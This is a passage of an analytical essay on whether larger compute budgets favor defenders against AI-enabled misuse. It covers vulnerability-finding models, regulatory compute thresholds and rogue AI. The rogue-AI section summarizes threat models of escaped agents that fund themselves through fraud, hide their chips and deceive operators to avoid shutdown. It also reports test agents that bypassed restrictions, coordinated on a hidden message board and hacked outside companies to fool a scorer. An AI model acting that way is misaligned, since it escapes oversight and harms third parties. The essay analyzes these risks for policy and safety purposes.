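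If the defender spends more and stops 99.99% of attempts instead of 99.9%, the attacker can restore the old odds by trying ten times as often. One attempt by Claude Opus on AISI's simulated company network cost $85. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $85,000 and 10,000 would cost $850,000. A criminal group with $1 million a year could pay for either.

This calculation is too pessimistic for the defender when attempts aren't independent. If they all rely on the same weakness and the defender has fixed it, they will all fail. A failed attempt can also set off an alarm. The calculation fits better when an attacker tries 1,000 different companies, each with its own weaknesses, and doesn't care which one they breach.

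The same defense helps much more against harms that require many successful attacks than against harms that require only one. A filter that stops 99.9% of fraudulent emails cuts the number that people read by a factor of 1,000, and probably reduces the money they lose by a similar factor. LeCun's example of content moderation is similar, since a social network that removes nearly all terrorist propaganda prevents most of the harm. But a government that stops nearly all attempts to release a dangerous pathogen may still face a pandemic, because a single release could be enough to start one.

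### What happens when both sides invest more

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They write the expected success of an attack as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. The same ratio of D to A can favor the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. For example, a wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as one along half the border, because an invader can go around the shorter wall.

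They apply this idea to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has discovered and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and a unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other, and that nobody adds new ones. They also assume that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The attacker then finds A flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of them. For A and D up to N, the expected number of zero days is

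S = A × (N − D)/N.

The table shows the result for a system with 1,000 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days for an attacker with equal effort | Zero days for an attacker with a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 |
| 500 | 250 | 25 |
| 900 | 90 | 9 |
| 990 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides begin investing in the search for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker gains. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further investment by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer zero days and eventually none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling (OD-scaling) and also find it in a model of ground invasions.

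A defender with ten times the attacker's budget cuts the number of zero days tenfold at every level. But even when the defender has found 99% of the flaws, the attacker can still expect to find one of the remaining flaws, which may be enough for a successful attack.

We can also use the formula to work out how far behind an attacker can be and still expect to find one zero day. Setting S to 1 gives A = N/(N − D). If the defender has found 500 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker needs only 2 units of effort, 250 times less than the defender has put in. This is the largest gap an attacker can overcome in a system of this size. In general, the largest gap is N/4, so an attacker who puts in 10,000 times less effort than the defender can expect a zero day only if there are at least 40,000 flaws to find.

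This result supports the contest claim for a single program with few flaws. However, the formula measures effort by the number of flaws found, not by compute. In AISI's hacking tests, success rose only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If compute affects flaw-finding similarly, an attacker with 10,000 times less compute would be much less than 10,000 times worse at finding flaws.

Investment favors the defender in the end only if the defender can eventually cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense. If a defender fires D interceptors at A missiles, and each interceptor hits with probability P, the expected number of missiles that get past the interceptors is

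A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each has a 90% chance of hitting, 1% of missiles get through, which is one out of 100 or ten out of 1,000. When both sides grow at the same rate, the number of missiles that reach the target keeps rising. Phishing may be closer to this case than to the software model, because people constantly receive new emails and a filter has some chance of missing each one. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work.

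They also expected that automated tools might find the same flaws as one another more often than human searchers do, which would help the defender. If attackers use models similar to the ones defenders used months earlier, the defenders may already have found many of the same flaws. But the formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone still has to write a patch, and every user has to install it.

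### What defenders did with a stronger model

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public. The aim was to let them fix their software before attackers had a similar model. These conditions were more favorable for defenders than Zuckerberg's scenario, where both sides have similar models and the defenders' only advantage is more compute.

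The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical in severity) in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

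By the end of July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) adds that Anthropic surveyed only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Together, the partners' work and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had turned up more than 33,000 flaws rated as serious. For 33,000 flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula implies that an attacker could expect to find one zero day with about 1/8,000 of the defenders' effort when the defenders had closed half of the flaws. This estimate is rough because attackers can't exploit every serious flaw.

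Outsiders can't check how many flaws the partners have fixed in their own products, but Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the open-source scans.

| Stage | Flaws by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
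| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, which left about 4,500 open as far as Anthropic knew. Some of these may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the reports without an outside review. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public. The later count includes minor flaws, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that maintainers are catching up.

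Slow patching greatly reduces the value of finding flaws first. In the earlier example of a system with 1,000 flaws, the defender finds 500 and the attacker finds 50. If the defender fixed all 500, the attacker would have 25 usable flaws. If the defender fixed only 12% of the 500, the attacker would have 47.

Defenders are mainly short of people. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. More compute would mostly add to the 37,966 possible flaws. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help maintainers, according to SecurityWeek. Claude can suggest fixes, but in Anthropic's own scanning product a person still has to approve each one.

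Companies can move faster when they fix their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. But *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that in April, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. A manager said at an internal meeting in May that the model was finding flaws faster than Microsoft could patch them.

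### Disputes over the count

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher about the project. It counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while the number of possible flaws had grown by almost 12,000. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 reports they published from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

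Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck goes too far when it takes the rise in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The open-source figures are therefore a poor guide to the project as a whole.

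The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the defenders had much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on the market, and the defenders' advantage was mostly that they were organized and had Anthropic's support.

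Attackers have made little use of the flaws so far. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck's interpretation is that the flaws were less useful to attackers than they were rated. Defenders may also have fixed the dangerous ones in time, or criminals may not have needed them because older weaknesses still worked. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

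Many defenders can't use the strongest abilities because the safeguards that block attackers also block defenders. The Hacker News describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 faced 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary customers, 46 for security teams with Anthropic's basic level of approved access, and none for teams approved to carry out test attacks. So a hospital that can afford plenty of compute also needs permission to use it for such tasks, and staff who can act on the results.

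### Harms that defenders can't fight with compute

Once someone has released a pathogen, compute can help with only part of the response. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. Moderna needed most of that time to test the vaccine on people and manufacture it, and a thousand times as much compute would not have reduced those months to days.

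Governments can respond to an attack faster if they stockpile masks, test sewage for new pathogens and keep vaccine factories ready in advance. None of these measures requires more compute than the attacker has. Zuckerberg hopes AI will speed up the development of cures, but this also depends on how quickly people can test and produce them.

More compute also gives defenders only limited help against sexual deepfakes. A website can use AI to detect and remove copies of a fake image, but it can't make people forget what they have seen or control copies on private phones.

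### Using the time that a lead provides

Even if a compute lead can't stop an attack, it may give society time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an existing AI ability without changing how far it has spread. The paper contrasts this with controlling which abilities developers create and who gets them.

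Bernardi and colleagues think controlling AI models becomes less practical as training costs fall. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of compute in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that tried to supervise every model above a certain level of ability would have to monitor ever smaller developers, and someday perhaps individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable, though they still want controls on the most advanced models.

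They divide adaptation according to when it takes effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defense makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterward. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving away secret designs. The manufacturer can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. It can train them to recognize such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files, which is defense. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers, so that a buyer of the stolen files doesn't know which designs to trust.

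To protect power grids and other infrastructure from attack, Bernardi and colleagues suggest AI-enhanced defense, along with spare capacity, plans for rapid repair and networks for sharing information. Measures like the last three take little or no compute, and small organizations can carry out many of them even if they never have as much compute as a leading laboratory.

The lead still matters because it lets people see what is coming. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading was the wrong approach to misuse. She called the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wanted governments to use it to prepare. This buffer resembles Heim and Pilz's critical period between an ability's discovery and its spread.

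How much a head start helps a defender depends on how people use it. Suppose a hospital has six months before attackers get a new ability. It needs one month to find the weaknesses in its equipment and eight more to replace the machines that nobody can patch, so it will finish three months late. A hundred times as much compute might cut the first month to a few hours, but replacing the machines would still take eight months. The hospital would have to order new machines sooner or disconnect the old ones from the internet.

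In hacking, defenders' lead has been short. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by October the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had the update. GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview in other ways, but for this kind of attack the lead lasted about six months at most. Publishing a patch can help an attacker by showing where the flaw was, so defenders have to install patches quickly as well as write them.

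Bernardi and colleagues point out that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. Fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and partly because pedestrians are more careful. Governments had many years to learn from road accidents, but they may have only months to respond to an attacker with a new AI ability.

### The best case for the defenders

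Defenders have some advantages that compute comparisons leave out. A software company can check its code with the best available model before release, while an attacker usually has to wait until afterward. If developers catch nearly every flaw before release, even a strong attacker will find little. Much of the backlog of flaws in 2026 came from code that people wrote before such models existed, and defenders have to fix each flaw only once. Anthropic expects important code to eventually be much more secure and hacking to be much less common.

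Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports this hope if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear. AI may help developers meet that condition by checking their code, but it also lets them write much more code. The Hacker News notes that patches written by AI can introduce security risks. Whether defenders reach the favorable end of the curve therefore depends on both the quality of new software and the speed of repairs to old software.

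According to the NCSC, better security habits would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. The success of those attacks therefore doesn't prove that AI favors offense.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues more broadly from history that new technologies have seldom upset the balance between attack and defense, citing a graph of deaths in conflict that has no clear long-run trend. Weapons changed enormously over the period, so if some had given attackers a lasting advantage, we might expect the death rate to have risen. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. A country may be easy to attack and still be at peace because nobody wants to attack it, or because its neighbors fear retaliation.

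*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears that the balance will be badly upset to the failed predictions that the world would collapse as oil ran short. High oil prices gave companies a reason to look for more oil and customers a reason to use less. Similarly, when attacks become cheaper and more common, potential victims have more reason to pay for protection and companies have more reason to sell it.

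The optimists' argument is most convincing when applied to fraud and ordinary hacking, where banks and businesses lose money, learn from their losses and can afford better defenses. It is less convincing for open-source software, because the volunteers who write the patches don't bear most of the losses from an attack. It is weakest for a pathogen that spreads worldwide, because millions could die before anyone had time to adjust.

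## Does a shortage of compute limit an AI system acting on its own?

A shortage of compute limits an AI system that has escaped from its developer and has to find its own chips, but not one that misbehaves on its developer's servers, where it already has a large actor's compute. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company from OpenAI's servers, probably using no more compute than a criminal group could afford.

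### How many copies a training budget can run

Training a model takes far more compute than running it once, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. If a model has N weights and trains on D tokens, training takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. The compute used for training is therefore enough to run the model for 6ND/2N = 3D tokens, whatever its size.

If D is 15 trillion, the training compute could generate 45 trillion tokens. A copy running at 10 tokens a second, somewhat faster than people speak, produces about 315 million a year, so the training compute could run about 140,000 such copies for a year. An escaped system with a ten-thousandth of that compute could run about 14 copies for a year.

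The estimate of 14 copies assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, and they usually aren't. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.8 million chip-hours. In 2025, it reported that each eight-chip server writing answers produced about 14,800 tokens a second. A ten-thousandth of V3's training compute is 35 hours on one such server, enough to run about 6 copies for a year instead of 14.

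However, an escaped system could keep the server for longer than 35 hours. Renting it for a full year would cost about $190,000, and in that time it could run almost 1,500 copies of V3. The number of copies depends on how many chips the system has and how large the model is, so comparing its compute with the laboratory's is little help in estimating it. A very large model such as Kimi K3 would need several servers to run at all.

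A copy of a model is also not equivalent to a human worker. AISI's hacking tests suggest that a model needs billions of tokens to do a week of a skilled person's work. Fourteen copies produce about 4.5 billion tokens in a year, which might amount to only a month of skilled work. This estimate is probably too low, because agents spend most of their tokens rereading earlier text, which takes less compute than the formula assumes. Those tokens would also cover 45 attempts on AISI's simulated company network, which Kimi K3 broke into once in ten tries. So even 14 copies could cause a threshold harm that needs only one break-in.

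### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the research funder Open Philanthropy, used the same kind of calculation in 2022 to argue that AI is dangerous. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The amount of compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

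Nearly all of the difference between Karnofsky's result and the 140,000 copies above comes from the size of the training run. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be enough to run 160,000 copies at Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs. His hypothetical model takes 2,000 times as much, a level that training runs would reach in about five years if they kept growing fivefold a year. An escaped system with a ten-thousandth of that compute could run 30,000 copies, as many as a large company has employees. The same compute gap would therefore protect people much less.

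Karnofsky argues that such a population could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more efficiently, so their number would keep growing. He says they might get around human attempts to switch off their servers by recruiting people to rent property and servers for them, or by deceiving the company that runs them into thinking they were doing their normal work. He also argues that other AIs would not keep them in check if the AIs cooperated with each other against humans.

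His calculation shows that a lack of numbers needn't stop AIs that want to take over. It doesn't show that they would want to, which he deliberately leaves for later posts, or that hundreds of millions of copies could coordinate without people noticing. His largest number applies only if the copies can use the developer's own chips. The compute-scale argument doesn't cover that case, because it assumes the attacker has less compute than the laboratory.

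Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since given an earlier date. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, based on the cluster sizes he expects by about 2027. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world might slow it down.

### Finding chips outside the laboratory

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines whether escaped AI agents could support themselves and multiply. It finds no decisive barrier to a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of human professionals. If the agents took over 5% of business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could rent chips through shell companies or buy gaming cards, which METR estimates make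 up about 10% of the compute available for running models. They could also spread their chips over many hidden sites to avoid a shutdown.

At the October 2026 price, $300 million a year would rent about 12,500 H100s. The largest data center has 120 times as many, but 12,500 could run more than two million copies of a model like DeepSeek-V3. The agents would first have to earn that money, competing with experienced criminals and getting past bank defenses that keep improving.

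They would also have to compete with legitimate companies to rent chips. If rent is $2.74 per chip-hour, an escaped system that earns $3 can slowly grow, while one that earns $2.50 will run out of money. Better AI may make this harder. According to Jack Clark's newsletter, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects compute to become more expensive as models improve, because each chip will do more valuable work. If one H100 could replace a software engineer who earns $200,000 a year, companies might pay up to $23 an hour for it. At that price, the escaped system's $300 million would rent only 1,500 chips. Its copies could do an engineer's work too, but they would have to find customers while hiding what they were.

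Karnofsky was more worried about a world in which people deliberately used little of their compute for AI. Anyone with money could then rent idle chips, and a single escaped system would face few competitors. During the chip shortage of 2026, an escaped system would have had more trouble renting chips.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested five leading models of early 2025 on 86 tasks that covered getting money and compute, copying their own weights, starting new copies and keeping them running. The models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights that had little protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving rapidly. The best agents now complete software tasks many times longer than those models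 could, so this result is a poor guide to current models.

An escaped agent could do without its own chips by paying to use someone else's model. It would then consist only of instructions and notes, which take up almost no space, but the company that runs the model could close the agent's account. An agent that runs an open-weight model on hijacked computers is harder to stop. Clark also describes research on computer worms that are operated by AI agents and spread without a central server that authorities could take offline. Most hijacked computers can run only small models, though, so such a worm would be less capable than the best agents.

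The skeptics' argument is therefore fairly strong for escaped systems in the near term. A system that starts with a few rented servers has to earn enough to pay its rent, pass checks and stay hidden, and people can deny it most of the world's chips once they know it exists. But the argument depends on someone noticing the system while it is small, and the system's share of the world's compute doesn't affect whether anyone does.

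### When the laboratory supplies the compute

An AI system on its developer's servers doesn't need to earn money or pass identity checks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that agents working on AI research could run unauthorized copies on the company's servers for their own purposes. A tiny share of a large company's compute would be plenty. One thousandth of what OpenAI was using in December 2025 is about 1,700 H100s, which would cost an outsider $42 million a year to rent.

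METR studied this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small unauthorized deployment, but that it would probably fail once people actively investigated it. An agent could have a motive without wanting power, because training rewards models for solving a problem by any means they can find, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The agents METR tested routinely cheated on its hardest tasks.

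The OpenAI agents that caused the July incident were also trying to cheat. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Some of the 898 tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them offline and unable to contact each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how stuck agents got around both restrictions and began sharing discoveries on an improvised message board.

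OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

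The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also used an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed. Modal told Axios that its platform was not compromised. According to The Decoder, login details on four other platforms were also compromised. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The agents' effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to fool.

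### How much compute the attack took

Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers published the attack's total compute, but we can make a rough estimate. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents' transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. If each of the 1,200 agents used 10 million, the total was 12 billion tokens, which would cost about $10,000 at the price AISI paid for Claude Opus. The agents may well have used much more, because some ran for days. If each agent cost $429, as much as one of GPT-6 Astra's break-ins to AISI's hardest network, the total was about $500,000.

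A criminal group with $1 million a year could pay either amount. The attack therefore didn't need all of a laboratory's compute, but it did need a very capable model with reduced safeguards and many agents running at once. An escaped copy of the same model might have carried out a similar attack with a few rented servers. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI in six days to investigate the attack, mostly to analyze records far too long for three people to read.

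On OpenAI's servers, the agents had many potential collaborators, which money can't easily buy. Each agent had its own budget, but they could pool the compute from separate runs by sharing results. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances on the test.

The incident also casts some doubt on the hope that good AIs will stop bad ones. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognized that it was outside their task and unethical. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from copying private data. But nearly all these agents were copies of one model, and most had the same reason to cheat. A defender would use a different model or give it different instructions. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack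 its infrastructure during ExploitGym when it gave them ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

### Other tests that reached real companies

Most of the other incidents reported in 2026 did less damage. Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three real organizations because people had set up the tests incorrectly, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic temporarily halted AI training in response. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers gave a simulated target a made-up company name that matched a real web address. Most of the models stayed inside the simulation, but a handful tried to get into the real site without being told to.

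A Meta model also hacked another company, days before Zuckerberg published his August essay. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. He counted at least three cases, including Meta's, of AI models hacking other companies, and asked how anyone could expect to control something far more capable.

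Even AISI, a government body that specializes in such tests, had an incident. Its *Incident Report* says that in late July, agents with internet access and some safety filters off took sustained action against real people and organizations. Willison (2026) reports that AISI found 19 cases in 122 attempts at two challenges. All 19 failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

In October, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during tests involving the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

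We can't tell from these cases how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Testers often turn off safeguards and give agents hard hacking tasks, so we should expect more attacks in tests than when paying customers use the agents. The testers could also stop the agents as soon as they knew what was happening.

### Who notices, and how quickly

OpenAI took a long time to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who later dealt with the damage didn't know how important this was. Hugging Face discovered and contained the attack on its systems and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. This supports METR's view that such activity doesn't last once someone actively investigates it, but the agents had more than a week before anyone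 did.

Outsiders may take even longer to notice rogue agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that agents had been using a public web-security service to get around internet restrictions since at least March 6. The agents had also tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government website. The researchers linked at least some of this activity to OpenAI's agents. If agents on a known company's servers can go unreported for six months, a small escaped population trying to hide could probably go unreported for at least as long.

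A laboratory's larger compute budget can help here if some of it goes to monitoring the laboratory's own models. A monitoring model with a tenth as many weights as the agents' model adds about 10% to the compute needed to run them if it reads every token they produce. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the agents unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

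## Should rules exempt AI work that uses little compute?

Lawmakers can reasonably exempt low-compute work from rules meant to uncover new dangers, because new abilities usually appear first in models trained with a lot of compute. The exemption makes less sense once an ability exists, since the compute needed to reproduce it falls every year. The main laws on advanced AI set a threshold for training compute and exempt most work below it. In effect, they apply the access claim to every developer below the threshold.

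### The limits in force

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk too, so staying under it doesn't guarantee an exemption.

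California's law, SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. This total includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning or other training the developer adds later (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Rule | Limit | Duties above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
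| California, all developers | 10^26 FLOP | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California, revenue above $500 million | 10^26 FLOP | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize assessments of catastrophic risk |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Report to the federal government |

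New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law, the RAISE Act, also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration has its own framework for advanced models but had not published it by mid-October 2026, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

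At the October 2026 rental price and the 40% rate assumed earlier, training with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's limit, costs $9.5 million, and training with 10^26 FLOP, California's limit, costs about $95 million. The criminal group with 42 chips would need about ten years to reach the EU's limit. The small state with 4,200 chips would reach California's limit in about a year.

The revoked American order set a lower compute limit for biological models than for others. Evo 2, the DNA model, took about 22 times as much compute as the biological limit but only a forty-fifth of the general limit.

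These laws also have limits unrelated to compute. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The attack probably did too little harm. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

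### A cheap first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the main defense of these limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that a limit should serve as an initial filter to select models for closer inspection, not as a measure of how harmful they are. Compute suits this purpose because it correlates with ability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities provides more information about it, but nobody can do that until the model exists. Heim and Koessler want such tests, rather than the compute figure, to determine what precautions a model needs.

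Exempting work that uses little compute also makes sense because the largest developers usually reach new abilities first. A regulator who watches only those developers can learn of a dangerous ability without needing a report from everyone who reproduces it later.

How accurate a compute limit needs to be depends on the rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that if a government requires developers above a limit to register their models, a badly placed limit may at worst cause some unnecessary paperwork. A rule that stops companies from releasing models can do much more damage if it covers the wrong ones, so it needs a careful comparison of costs and benefits. The paper adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

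California's legislators removed models below the compute limit from the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis. But the law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then require more legislation. For now, the law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the limit but doesn't require them to.

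### What the limits don't count

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these limits in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that lawmakers who rely on a limit overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

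Later models are evidence for her argument. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts it above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which anyone can download, came out two and a half years later and is much more capable than GPT-4, but it took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold.

A limit on training compute also doesn't account for what a model gains from inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the limit could become as powerful as one above it if its user let it run for longer. This works only up to a point, because a model as weak as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. Counting inference toward the limit would be awkward because the total would depend on how each user ran the model. The paper suggests keeping the 10^26 limit and adding a second, lower one for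 some systems.

Most fine-tuning is also exempt. SB 53 covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP, so it doesn't cover someone who downloads a large model and adapts it with little compute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a covered model, according to the California Assembly. The 100-million-token job described earlier takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 700,000 times less than that limit.

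Compute limits are harder to apply to distillation, because much of the useful compute went into training another company's model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to address this with a separate test, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. University researchers trained s1-32B for about $19, far below that threshold.

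Even the compute that the laws count is hard to check. Ansari notes that the EU and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

Criminals would ignore a duty to publish a transparency report wherever the compute limit was set, so the limit affects misuse mainly by determining which models developers must assess before strangers can download them. If a dangerous open-weight model falls below the limit, it may be released without anyone having to look for the danger.

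### Why a lower limit would catch the wrong people

An obvious response is to lower the limit until it covers the compute that attackers use. Puri tested this idea by comparing his simulated campaigns with ordinary uses of AI. His figures for the ordinary uses, converted to FLOP, are:

| Ordinary work | Compute |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls at a 20-person call center for a day | 10^13 to 10^14 |
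| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for phishing for a day | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognizing objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^17 to 10^18 |
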